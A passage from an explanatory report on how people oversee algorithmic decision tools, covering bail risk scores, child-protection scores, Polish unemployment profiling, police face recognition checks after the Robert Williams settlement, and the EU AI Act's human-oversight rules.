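| Rules of the subject itself | Not tested as training, though lay people missed most errors that depended on such rules |
| Regular reports comparing outputs with outcomes | Not tested, though doctors did not draw the right conclusions from individual patients |
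| Regular work without the system | Recommended after the Polish study, but not tested |

The practice cases should include right outputs as well as wrong ones, because people who see only failures may learn to reject everything. Trainers need to include more errors than staff will meet in ordinary work, or there will be too few to learn from, so they should also tell staff the real error rate. For each wrong output, the trainer should show which piece of evidence would have revealed the mistake.

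An operator with enough staff can test its own training course cheaply. It could train a randomly chosen half of its staff first, then give everyone the same cases with known answers, some with planted errors, before training the rest. It should count both the wrong outputs that people reject and the right ones they accept. Repeating the test six months later would show whether the training lasts.

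## What has happened when courts and welfare agencies gave officials a score?

Most of the experiments described so far used cases with known answers, and the participants' choices affected nobody. Courts and welfare agencies have also given scores to officials deciding real cases about bail, child protection and help for the unemployed. In the courts, the scores have changed decisions less than reformers hoped. The most encouraging result comes from a child protection agency in Colorado, where children seem to have done better even though staff did not investigate more of the families with high scores.

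### The outcome nobody sees

Researchers can find out whether the police rearrested a defendant whom a judge released, but nobody can learn what a jailed defendant would have done outside. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decisions select which cases have an outcome to study. It also affects child protection, where an agency learns much more about the families it investigates than about the others.

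Suppose one judge releases 50 of 100 defendants, and the police rearrest 5 of them. A second judge, with similar defendants, releases 80, and the police rearrest 12. The first judge has the lower rearrest rate, 10% compared with 15%. But if the second judge released everyone the first would have released and 30 more, then about 7 of those 30 were rearrested and 23 were not. The first judge would have jailed all 30, and her rearrest rate does not count the 23 she would have jailed needlessly.

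### A randomised trial in Dane County

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe what they believe was the first randomised trial of a risk score in real court hearings. The trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides at a defendant's first hearing whether to release him on a signed promise to return (a signature bond) or require him to deposit money with the court before he is released (cash bail).

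The Public Safety Assessment uses a defendant's age and criminal history, but not race or gender, to score the defendant's risk of missing court, of committing a new crime and of committing a violent one. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail. Court staff calculated the scores and recommendation for every case, but they gave the judge a printout of them, along with the information used to produce them, only if the case number ended in an even digit. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the lawyers sometimes told her about the defendant's record, job or family.

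The results published so far cover 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) compares the judge's decisions with the recommendations, including those she never saw. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
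| Judge set cash bail when the formula recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Judge set cash bail when the formula recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Judge set cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The printout increased the share of decisions that matched the recommendation by about one in 18. It shifted cash bail towards defendants with higher scores but hardly changed the total.

To find out whether the decisions improved, the researchers had to get round the selective labels problem. They counted two kinds of error: releasing someone on a signature bond whom the police then arrest for a new crime, and setting cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Nobody can observe the second kind in a single case. But chance decided which cases came with a printout, so the share of defendants who would be rearrested after a signature bond, q, should be about the same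 in both groups. In each group,

errors = released and rearrested + (1 − q − released and not rearrested)

When we subtract one group's errors from the other's, q disappears, leaving only quantities that researchers can count. In the figures that Imai and colleagues published, when the judge had no printout, 22.4% of defendants were released and then rearrested, and 52.4% were released and not rearrested. With the printout, the shares were 21.3% and 53.1%, so the error rate was a little under 2 percentage points lower. With fewer than 1,000 cases in each group, however, the 95% interval on these raw counts runs from about 9 points fewer errors to more than 5 points more. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data and a more refined method and also found no significant effect, though a modest benefit or harm remains possible.

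The trial had no group in which the score alone determined the decision, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could still set limits on how well it would have done. Where the judge followed the recommendation, the score alone would have led to the same decision. Where the judge released a defendant despite a recommendation of cash bail, the defendant's later behaviour shows whether the judge or the recommendation was right. How a defendant would have behaved is unknown only where the formula recommended release and the judge set cash bail, which happened in 9% of cases without the printout and 7% with it. The researchers calculated the results under the best and worst assumptions about those defendants.

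Even with that uncertainty, following the score alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did. If an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a new arrest, the judge's decisions without the printout were clearly better than following the score. At lower ratios, the data did not show which was better. In a 2024 preprint, Ben-Michael and colleagues put the threshold at 1.63 for missed court dates but only 0.35 for violent crime, which was so rare that nearly all cash bail counts as unnecessary by that standard.

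This result depends partly on where officials had set the cut-off. The formula recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, while the judge set it for about 25%. A more lenient formula using the same scores would have made fewer unnecessary bail recommendations and might have compared better with the judge. Llama 3, an open language model that the researchers also tested, was also harsher than the judge.

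The Dane County decisions also all came from one judge, and judges may differ greatly in how well they override an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) studied bail decisions elsewhere and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of them did no better than if they had chosen which cases to override at random. The Dane County judge may have been unusually good, or the recommendations there unusually harsh.

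Imai and colleagues found some signs that the printout made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men whose scores were high, but only 400 of the cases involved women. The printout had little effect on racial differences in the judge's decisions.

### Kentucky changes the default

Kentucky has used algorithms to assess defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. The version it introduced in March 2011 scored each defendant from 0 to 24, with 0–5 counting as low risk, 6–13 as moderate and 14–24 as high. Judges at first saw only the predicted risk. According to *Algorithmic Help* (2023), from the economics research newsletter Plausibly Exogenous, from June 2011 they also received a recommendation for lenient bail, but only in cases below a cut-off. Judges could still set cash bail in those cases if they gave a reason.

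This change let Albright (2025) separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. The predictions stayed the same, so if judges became more lenient only in cases that now came with a recommendation, the recommendation was probably the cause. Lenient decisions increased by 30–40% for cases near the cut-off.

Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced a judge's liability for mistakes. In simplified form, a judge releases a defendant when

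p × B < J

where p is the chance that he will commit a crime, B is the blame she expects if he does, and J is what it is worth to her to avoid jailing him. If an official recommendation to release him halves B, she will release defendants who are twice as risky, although she has learned nothing new about any of them. The results fit this explanation but do not prove it, since a judge might also read the recommendation as expert advice.

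The Intercept (2020) reports that release without cash bail rose by 13 percentage points after the reform, but that more than half of the gain had disappeared by early 2016. Nobody supervised how judges used the scores, and judges faced no penalty for ignoring them. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that risk scores had little or no effect on incarceration in Kentucky or Virginia, and that judges differed widely.

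A 2019 study, also by Albright, found that judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. Megan Stevenson told The Intercept that judges treated the moderate label as low risk for white defendants and as higher risk for Black defendants. The gap could also arise without any judge treating two similar people differently, for example if counties with more Black defendants had stricter judges. Either way, a Black defendant with a moderate score was less likely to benefit from the reform than a white defendant with the same label, and checking only the scores for unfair treatment would not have revealed this.

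Pretrial officers, who administer the assessments, can override an output before it reaches the judge, according to Riley (2024), who interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions in eight US jurisdictions. A study that compares only the judge's decision with the score she received would miss those earlier changes.

*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, concludes that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It also finds that researchers know little about how responses to a score vary across judges and courts.

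### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The score estimates the risk that the agency will later remove the child from home. For a time, the software miscalculated some information about families' earlier contact with child welfare services, so staff saw wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores staff saw with the ones they should have seen.

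Staff were more likely to investigate a family when the displayed score was lower than it should have been. Later visits supported many of these choices. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, more than half of the investigations led caseworkers to open a case for services.

*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* points out in its summary of the study that staff could do this because they had access to the correct records. They may not have noticed anything wrong with the software. If they read each family's file and gave the score little weight, they would have been protected against bad scores but gained little from good ones.

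After the county introduced the tool, the share of investigations that led to no services fell from 63% to 56%. Staff may have become better at choosing whom to investigate, or something else may have changed between the two periods. The figure also depends on the judgement of caseworkers at the same agency, and it excludes children in families that staff did not investigate.

### Better choices without following the score

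*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested a similar score in a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to discuss new reports, and sent an investigator to about 30% of the families. For randomly chosen households, the team could also look up each child's score from 1 to 20. A score of 15 meant a 14% chance that the agency would remove the child within two years, and a score of 20 meant 48%. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months, and households that were reported again stayed in the same group.

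The score summarised the family's history with the agency but did not reflect the new allegation, which the team read aloud before anyone looked up the score. This resembles the human-first order, except that nobody had to record a view before seeing the score. Teams could ignore the score, but their notes show that they consulted it in at least 73% of cases.

Grimon and Mills measured the results with hospital records, which exist whether or not the agency investigated a child. When teams had access to the score, children had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, or about 34 fewer per 1,000 children. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time (p = 0.068), just above the usual 5% cutoff. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit improved by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not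 how to combine them, and another reasonable method gave p = 0.10. They detected no change in how often people reported the children again or how often the agency removed them. The trial is good evidence that the score did not harm children overall, and promising but weaker evidence that it helped them.

Teams investigated no more families than before, and no more of those with high scores, so the benefit did not come from following the score. But they chose differently among families in other respects. Among children the teams decided not to investigate, those in the score group later came to less harm. Households had been assigned to the groups at random and nobody had investigated these children, so this suggests that the teams had become better at recognising who was safe, although the difference was significant only at the 10% level. When investigators visited, they found existing injuries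 on about 11% of children in the score group, compared with 6% in the other group.

Teams had good reasons not to treat a high score as an instruction to investigate. The score predicted how likely a child was to be removed from home, but the team had to decide whether an investigation would help. Many children with high scores had recently had an investigation, and another visit might have achieved little. A family could also have a long history with the agency while the new report described nothing that counted as abuse under state law.

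The score seems to have changed what teams discussed. Their notes more often mentioned siblings or custody, and more often used words about timing, such as "new" or "prior". Each increase was about four percentage points. Nearly all the reduction in harm came from complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams the work of piecing together a long family history, so they could give more attention to the new allegation. But they cannot rule out that seeing any number would have reminded teams to consider the past.

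The results on race are large but uncertain. Among children with below-median scores, teams without access to the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than another child. Teams with access investigated the two groups at similar rates. But the trial included only about 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23. An earlier version of the paper also reported a highly statistically significant reduction in differences in harm between advantaged and disadvantaged groups. The researchers later traced that significance to a problem with their statistical software. The corrected estimates still suggest that the differences shrank, but the reduction could be due to chance.

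Grimon and Mills could not legally let the score decide alone, so they estimated what would have happened if it had. They concluded that teams with the score probably did better than the score would have done by itself, and better than they would have done if they had been required to investigate every high-scoring family. These conclusions depend on statistical assumptions, whereas the comparison between teams with and without the score is based on random assignment.

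The score seems to have helped the Colorado teams more than the printout helped the Dane County judge, perhaps because the teams and their algorithm had different information. The teams had the allegation, which the algorithm lacked, and the algorithm condensed records that would have taken them a long time to read. Team members also decided together, so one person could question another's reading of the score. The trial did not vary either feature separately.

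### Clerks who almost never disagreed

Poland's job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. A clerk entered each person's details and interview answers. According to GISWatch, the software gave each item a score from 0 to 8 and calculated the profile from the total. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, reports that 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

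People in the third profile had the most to lose. They could apply for some help in theory, but job centres offered them little in practice, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* adds that they were formally excluded from most programmes designed to get people into work, and that nobody could appeal against a profile.

The clerk could accept or refuse the computer's choice, but early statistics showed that clerks changed the profile in well under 1% of cases. The Dane County judge, by comparison, departed from about 25% of the recommendations she saw. It is hard to believe that the clerks had so little to correct, because the system reduced a person's situation to a few fixed choices. For example, a question about the main obstacle to finding work sounded open-ended, but the clerk had to pick one of 22 answers.

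The way the work was organised explains the clerks' behaviour better. AlgorithmWatch points to a contradiction in the government's aims. The labour ministry described the tool as advisory but also wanted local offices to make more standardised decisions, and every override made them less so. The ministry had not published how the scoring worked, so a clerk who doubted a profile could not easily show what was wrong with it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, trace the clerks' behaviour to government policy, the job centres, the clerks' professional role and the technology. Better training about automation bias would have addressed only some of these causes.

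The override figures may also understate clerks' influence. A clerk who chose among 22 answers could have affected the profile before it appeared, and so had no need to override it. The government eventually decided to scrap the system.

### Making it costly to disagree

Kentucky's judges had to give a reason for overriding a recommendation but not for following one. This requirement was easy to meet because nobody checked the reasons, and judges gradually returned to their old habits. A stricter rule might have preserved more of the reform, but it would also have given whoever set the cut-off more power over the judges.

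Political pressure can have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examined judges who faced competitive elections. Just before a vote, they became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. In the formula above, releasing someone against a recommendation carried a larger penalty for the judge, because an opponent could use the release in the campaign. Rates of misconduct barely changed, so following more of the recommendations did little for public safety.

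Angelova and colleagues' finding that most judges override no better than at random supports some restriction on overrides, because fewer of them should mean better decisions. The Colorado trial suggests the opposite for teams that know things the algorithm does not. The effect of a rule depends on whether it deters bad overrides more than good ones. Suppose that judges make 100 overrides, of which 40 improve the decision and 60 make it worse. If a burdensome form deters half of each kind, 20 good and 30 bad ones remain, and the judges would still do better never to override. If having to give a reason deters 50 of the bad ones and only 10 of the good ones, 30 good and 10 bad ones remain, and the overrides become worthwhile. None of these studies measured whether a duty to give reasons deters bad overrides more than good ones.

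An operator could also ask officials for a reason whether they follow the score or override it, at least in a random sample of cases. Agreeing with the score would then require as much explanation as overriding it, and a reviewer could compare the reasons when officials treat the same score differently for different people.

Written reasons may become a weaker test as AI takes over the writing. The Decoder reports on an experiment in which judges in Pakistan used an assistant based on GPT-4. Training made them more likely to decide cases themselves and use the assistant only to write up their reasoning. This protects the judge's independence, but it also lets her produce a fluent justification in seconds, whether the override is good or bad.

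## How should people check face recognition matches in police work?

When police search for a face, several people handle the result in turn, whereas a judge usually receives one score and makes one decision. Each person may know what the previous one concluded, so three or four people can approve an arrest based on a mistake by the software. Forensic scientists have developed ways to stop one person's conclusion from influencing the next person's, but have hardly tested them on face searches.

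### From a camera image to an arrest

When a shop camera films a thief, a detective may send a still from the video, called the probe image, to the police's face recognition unit. Software compares it with a database of photographs, such as mugshots, and returns a ranked list of candidates, usually with a similarity score for each. An examiner compares the candidates with the probe image and picks one or none. In slides from 2026, Courthouse Libraries BC, a Canadian legal library service, lists a further step in which a second person verifies the choice.

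The detective then receives a name as an investigative lead, which is a suggestion about whom to investigate. She may show a witness a line-up containing the suspect's photograph and several others. If the witness picks the suspect, the detective may ask for an arrest warrant.

Police must make all four design choices when checking face recognition matches, but the human-first order needs some adapting. The examiner has no candidate to judge until the software has run, so before then she can only record what the probe image shows.

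### Why the witness may add little

The software looks for the faces most like the probe, so a larger database gives it more chances to find a close lookalike. Suppose one person in 100,000 looks enough like the thief to fool a careful examiner. A database of 50,000 people would contain an average of 0.5 such people, and a database of five million would contain about 50. If the thief isn't in the database, every candidate is innocent, but the first few may still look very much like him.

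The same resemblance can fool a witness. The strength of her identification depends on a ratio:

strength = chance that she picks the suspect if he is guilty / chance that she picks him if he is innocent

Suppose a witness would pick a guilty suspect out of a line-up 60% of the time. If the detective found the suspect through phone records, an innocent suspect would look no more like the thief than the other people in the line-up, and she might pick him 10% of the time. She is then six times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one, so if the chance of guilt was 50% before the line-up, it rises to 86% when she picks him. If software chose the suspect because his face looked like the thief's, she might pick him 50% of the time even if he is innocent. She is then only 1.2 times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one, and the chance of guilt rises only to 55%.

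Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams. His lawyer Philip Mayor told Michigan Public that police had in essence "used a computer to create a rigged lineup" (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024).

Lookalikes can mislead fingerprint examiners too. In 2004 the FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, to the train bombings in Madrid. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, point out that Mayfield's print was remarkably similar to the bombing suspect's, and that the FBI found it because its software could search tens of millions of prints. They suggest that examiners may need to demand a closer resemblance when a candidate comes from a large database. None of the dozens of laboratories they had looked at seemed to have guidelines on this.

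### Moving the true match around the list

*Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012) tested whether the order of a candidate list affects examiners. The researchers added test cases to the ordinary work of 23 fingerprint examiners, who did not know they were taking part. Each examiner received 160 marks of low or medium quality, with 10 or 20 candidates for each. Most lists contained no match. In the others, the researchers put the true match at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom.

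Examiners missed the true match 27% of the time, and its position in the list made no clear difference overall. They missed 26% of matches at the top, 26% at the bottom and around 30% in between. But they spent longest on a match when it was at the top, and when they compared faces quickly, they were more likely to miss a match lower down.

They also wrongly declared a match 49 times in 55,200 comparisons, mostly with prints in the first two places. In 37 of these cases they had marked more than one print on the same list as a match, which suggests they clicked by mistake. The remaining 12 errors were also mostly near the top. Position may not be the only reason, since the software ranks similar prints highly and similar prints are easier to confuse.

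Changing the similarity scores had less effect than changing the order. In a third experiment, the researchers changed both, and neither affected the overall share of matches that examiners missed. So the evidence that position matters is weaker than the study's reputation suggests, and it mostly concerns how long examiners look and what happens when they hurry. The database also held only about 3,000 people's prints, so examiners probably saw few close lookalikes.

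### When people know the software's answer

Seeing a prior judgment about whether two faces match changes how readily people declare a match. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to compare 12 pairs of similar faces. Some were told, by a label on each pair, that a computer or another person had judged the faces to be the same person or different people. The labels were equally likely to be right or wrong.

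| Label | Judged "same" when the faces matched | Judged "same" when they did not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

The labels did not detectably change how well the volunteers could tell whether two faces belonged to the same person. A "same" label made them more willing to accept any pair as a match, including pairs that showed different people. Labels from a person and from a computer had about the same effect, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgement than said they distrusted a computer's. A second examiner may therefore be as easily influenced by a colleague as by the software.

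A face recognition algorithm's answer may influence people more when the image is poor, as police images often are. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that the algorithm's answer had more influence when masks hid part of the face.

In a real search, the examiner chooses from a list. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 members of the public a probe image from a real investigation and three candidates. They had found the candidates by searching online for similar-looking people, so all three were presumably innocent. They randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84.

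People rated a face as more like the probe when it had a higher score, but the score did not affect whom they picked. Candidates with each score received about a third of the choices. More worryingly, 74% of people picked somebody, and only 25% said that none of the candidates was the criminal. In a second task, the researchers described one randomly chosen candidate as having committed similar crimes, and people picked that candidate most often. The participants were untrained, and most did badly on a memory test about the details they had seen, so the results are better evidence of how a list can mislead than of how often it misleads professionals.

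Answering before they saw the system's answer did not make people good at correcting its errors. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people saw pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds, answered, saw the answer of a system that was right 92.3% of the time, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, still well below the system's. They switched to the system's answer 1,513 times when it was right and 138 times when it was wrong. Those 138 switches were about 18% of all answers on pairs the system got wrong.

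Hua and colleagues found that people changed their answers more often when they had seen the faces for only two seconds. They did not find that the shorter viewing time made people accept more of the system's errors, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, too few to settle the question. Participants also could not look at the faces again after seeing the system's answer, whereas an examiner could.

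### Training and unusual ability

Police could give the work to better examiners. Specialist facial examiners reliably outperform novices, according to Hua and colleagues, but experience alone does not guarantee good results. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 12 studies in which facial reviewers' training did not improve their accuracy overall.

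Another option is to recruit super-recognisers, people with an unusual natural ability to recognise faces. London's Metropolitan Police set up a unit of them in 2014, and other forces, including Thames Valley, have done the same. Super-recognisers do better than other people on average, but individuals vary greatly. Curley and colleagues describe a study of 30 police officers who had passed a screening test for the ability. Only three were consistently more accurate on three difficult face-matching tests. A force that wants super-recognisers should therefore test candidates repeatedly on images like those in its own cases.

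Being good at recognising faces may not protect people from being influenced by others' judgements either. Curley and colleagues showed 195 people short security videos, each followed by a photograph, and asked whether the two showed the same person. For some videos, participants first read that a super-recogniser had declared a match or a non-match. When the person in the photograph was in the video, being told of a match made participants more accurate, more confident and faster. Participants with better face recognition ability were not less influenced by these statements. But only one participant scored high enough to count as a super-recogniser, so the experiment cannot show how a unit of super-recognisers would respond.

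### Keeping one judgement out of the next

Forensic scientists have four main remedies, which an operator could combine.

In linear sequential unmasking, an examiner describes the evidence from the crime scene before seeing any material from a suspect. For a face, she would record the visible features, such as the shape of an ear or a scar, and note what shadows or blurring hide. She would open the candidate list only after this, and would document any later change to her description. This makes it harder to see a mole on a candidate's face and then "find" it in a blurred patch of the crime scene image. Curley and colleagues recommend the method but did not test it.

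**Hiding the scores and shuffling the list** would leave the examiner with no reason to give the first candidate more attention. But it would also remove useful information, because the true match, if there is one, is usually near the top of the ranking. Dror and Wertheim wanted to know whether the ranking helps examiners before recommending its removal. As a compromise, the examiner could record a decision on the shuffled list, then see the scores, and give a reason if she changes her mind.

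**A case manager should act as a go-between for the detective and the examiner.** The case manager knows about the investigation but tells the examiner only what the comparison requires. In an early experiment that Stewart and Kukucka cite, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements after being led to believe that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. The examiner doesn't need such information, but the detective does. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was heavily pregnant, for a carjacking. Michigan Public reports that the real offender had not been visibly pregnant. A detective could have noticed this mismatch, but someone comparing only faces could not.

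**The second examiner should not know the first examiner's answer.** In the Mayfield case, two more FBI examiners agreed with the first, but they knew what he had concluded. Hiding the conclusion is not enough if colleagues only send each other matches to verify, because the request then reveals the answer. The second examiner should receive the probe with the whole list, shuffled, and this should also happen in some cases where the first examiner picked nobody.

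The figures from Howard and colleagues suggest what blinding alone might achieve. If two people each wrongly accept 19% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept 3.6%. If the second person knows that the first said "same" and so accepts 25%, both will accept 4.8%. Both results are much better than 19%, but too optimistic for database searches, because a close lookalike that fools one person will probably fool the other. Requiring two people to agree also means missing more true matches. If two blind checkers each recognise 70% of true matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will recognise only 49%.

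### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

In 2018 a man stole watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Face recognition software wrongly flagged Robert Williams's driving licence photo as a likely match for the man in the security video, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. Police then showed a photo line-up to a security consultant who had watched the video but not witnessed the theft itself, and she picked Williams. In January 2020 officers arrested him outside his home, in front of his family, and held him for about 30 hours.

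The consultant's choice added almost nothing to the case. She compared Williams's photograph with the same video the software had used, so police had two opinions about one piece of evidence. Williams sued in 2021. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, he accused the detective of misleading the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application. He also alleged that the city had no policy on face recognition and had failed to train its officers.

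Detroit settled with Williams for $300,000 in June 2024, without admitting liability. The city also agreed to the rules attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024). The main terms cover all four design choices: independence, order, explanation and training.

| Term | Design choice | What it leaves open |
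|---|---|---|
| A second examiner and a supervisor must sign each lead, and two commanding officers must approve an arrest in writing | Independence | They all work for the police, and the second examiner may know the first one's choice |
| The officer running a photo line-up must not know who the suspect is, and no one may tell the witness about the face search | Independence | The suspect may still look more like the offender than the others do |
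| Police need reliable evidence from another source before a line-up, and may not arrest someone on a lead and a line-up alone | Order of work | Detectives may look for that evidence with the suspect's name already in mind |
| The lead report must describe faults and edits in the probe, and say how many other photographs of the candidate the database holds | What people see | It need not say how often such leads are wrong |
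| Detectives must learn how searches work, why poor images mislead, and that the technology is less accurate for people with darker skin | Training | The terms do not require practice cases with feedback |

A detective could find it very useful to know how many other photographs of the matched person are in the database. If the database holds five pictures of a man and the search returned only an old one, the detective has a reason to doubt the match.

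Requiring other evidence before a line-up probably offers the most protection. It gives police a reason besides his face to suspect the man in the line-up, although it does not make the witness's choice any stronger. Keeping the photograph found by the search out of the line-up achieves less than it seems to, because a lookalike will still resemble the culprit in a different photograph.

The rules for choosing the other people in the line-up don't solve this problem. Police must choose people who fit the witness's description, but not ones who look so much like the suspect that someone who knows him might struggle to tell them apart. If software picked the suspect out of a large database because he looks like the offender, he may still stand out from people who only have the right age, build and hair.

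Detroit's procedure also has no case manager. Before running a search, an examiner must fill in a form stating the crime and the probable role of the person in the probe image. A colleague could fill in the form instead and give the examiner only the image. The form also helps the examiner check that the search is allowed, since police may now search only in cases of serious violence or the most serious kind of home invasion. An examiner would have to refuse a request about stolen watches like the one that led to Williams.

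### Since the settlement

Detroit had begun changing its policies after Woodruff's arrest, according to MIRS News' *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*, and the settlement stops the city from weakening them before June 2028. The police also had until about the end of 2024 to audit cases since 2017 in which a face search led to an arrest or warrant. They had to notify the prosecutor if an arrest rested only on the lead from the search, or only on that lead and a line-up.

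The department must tell its civilian board every week how many searches it ran and how many produced leads. The rules don't require it to count the leads that pointed to the wrong person, so the board could know how much the system is used without learning how accurate it is.

The United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face recognition by March 2026, mostly of Black people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. One man, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in custody. This count can't be turned into an error rate because nobody knows how many searches police ran or how many mistakes remain undiscovered. Professional standards are still developing. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, an international body of specialists, was taking comments on draft guidance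 about investigative leads until May 2026.

British police use face recognition both to search stored images and to scan crowds for people on a watchlist. In 2020 the Court of Appeal considered a challenge to live scanning by South Wales Police. Part of the force's defence was that officers would not act on a match unless a person had checked it. The court did not accept that this check made up for the force's failure to investigate whether the software was biased, and noted that people also make mistakes, particularly in identification. In December 2025 the Home Office published tests of the software that police use to search the national database. At some settings, it produced more false matches for Black and Asian people than for white people. An operator that chooses such a setting gives its examiners more innocent Black and Asian candidates to reject, and Stewart and Kukucka's results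 suggest that people find it hard to reject a whole list.

### Must the two people check separately?

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act covers systems that identify people remotely by comparing them with a database. A deployer may not act on an identification from such a system unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority. The rule does not cover a passport gate that only confirms that a traveller is who she claims to be.

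Recital 73, which explains the rule's purpose but is not binding, says that the two verifiers can come from one organisation or several, and may "include the person operating or using the system". So an examiner who runs a search and picks a candidate could apparently be the first verifier, and a colleague in the same office the second. The Act does not require either to be independent of the police force.

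It also does not say that the second person must be blind to the first one's answer. "Separately" could mean only that two people each make and record a check. The recital gives this reading some support, since it says that automatic records of the separate verifications in the system's logs could be enough and that the rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delay. A stricter reading is that each person must reach a conclusion without relying on the other's. This fits the rule's purpose better, because a second person who defers to the first offers little protection against a wrong match. On either reading, a signature from someone who never looked at the images should not count. Detroit's second examiner would probably satisfy the looser reading if she compared the faces herself, but might fail the stricter one.

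Police may not have to follow the rule, because it does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A country could therefore exempt the searches in which a mistake is most likely to lead to someone being detained.

Two examiners can both accept a close lookalike even if neither sees the other's answer, because Article 14(5) requires them to verify the identification, not to find other evidence against the person. Article 26 bars police from basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the output of a search of recorded images. Under Detroit's stricter rule, a line-up does not count as the other evidence needed. A European force would meet even the strict reading of "separately" if it adopted Detroit's rule and its software withheld the first examiner's answer until the second had recorded hers.

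## What do laws require of the human role?

*EU AI Act human oversight* points out that the two-person rule for identification is the only part of the EU's AI Act that fixes how many people must check an output. The rest of the Act and comparable rules in Britain and North America mostly require a competent person with the power to overrule the system, and leave the operator to arrange that person's work. None of these rules specifies whether she should judge the case before seeing the output, or requires proof that she catches errors.

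### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The AI Act's strictest duties concern high-risk systems, including many used in welfare, hiring, policing and the courts. The Act divides these duties between the operator and the provider, usually the company that developed the system.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's limitations, "remain aware" of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. The provider must make this awareness possible but doesn't have to show that it reduces over-reliance, so a lenient regulator might accept a paragraph about automation bias in the manual.

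Article 26(2) requires the operator to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to support them. The requirement of authority is the closest the Act comes to requiring independence. A radiologist employed by the hospital that bought the software can qualify if she is free to overrule the software, and so can a reviewer whose employer profits from refusals. Article 26(3) leaves the operator free to organise its own resources for oversight, so it can choose whether the person makes a judgment before or after seeing the algorithm's output.

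Two articles require information to be given, mainly to parties other than the decider. Under Article 13, the provider must give the operator instructions that cover the system's accuracy, when it may fail and how to interpret its output. The operator need not put any of this on the decider's screen. Under Article 86, a person harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the operator to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation could help that person decide whether to appeal, but it comes too late to help the decider.

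Article 4, which applies to ordinary systems as well as high-risk ones, used to require providers and operators to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, weakened this duty in July 2026. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The lawmakers explained that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small firms. The change probably reduces protection against wrong outputs only slightly, since doctors who had taken a 20-hour course still followed bad advice. It does not affect Article 26, so people who oversee high-risk systems will still need the necessary training.

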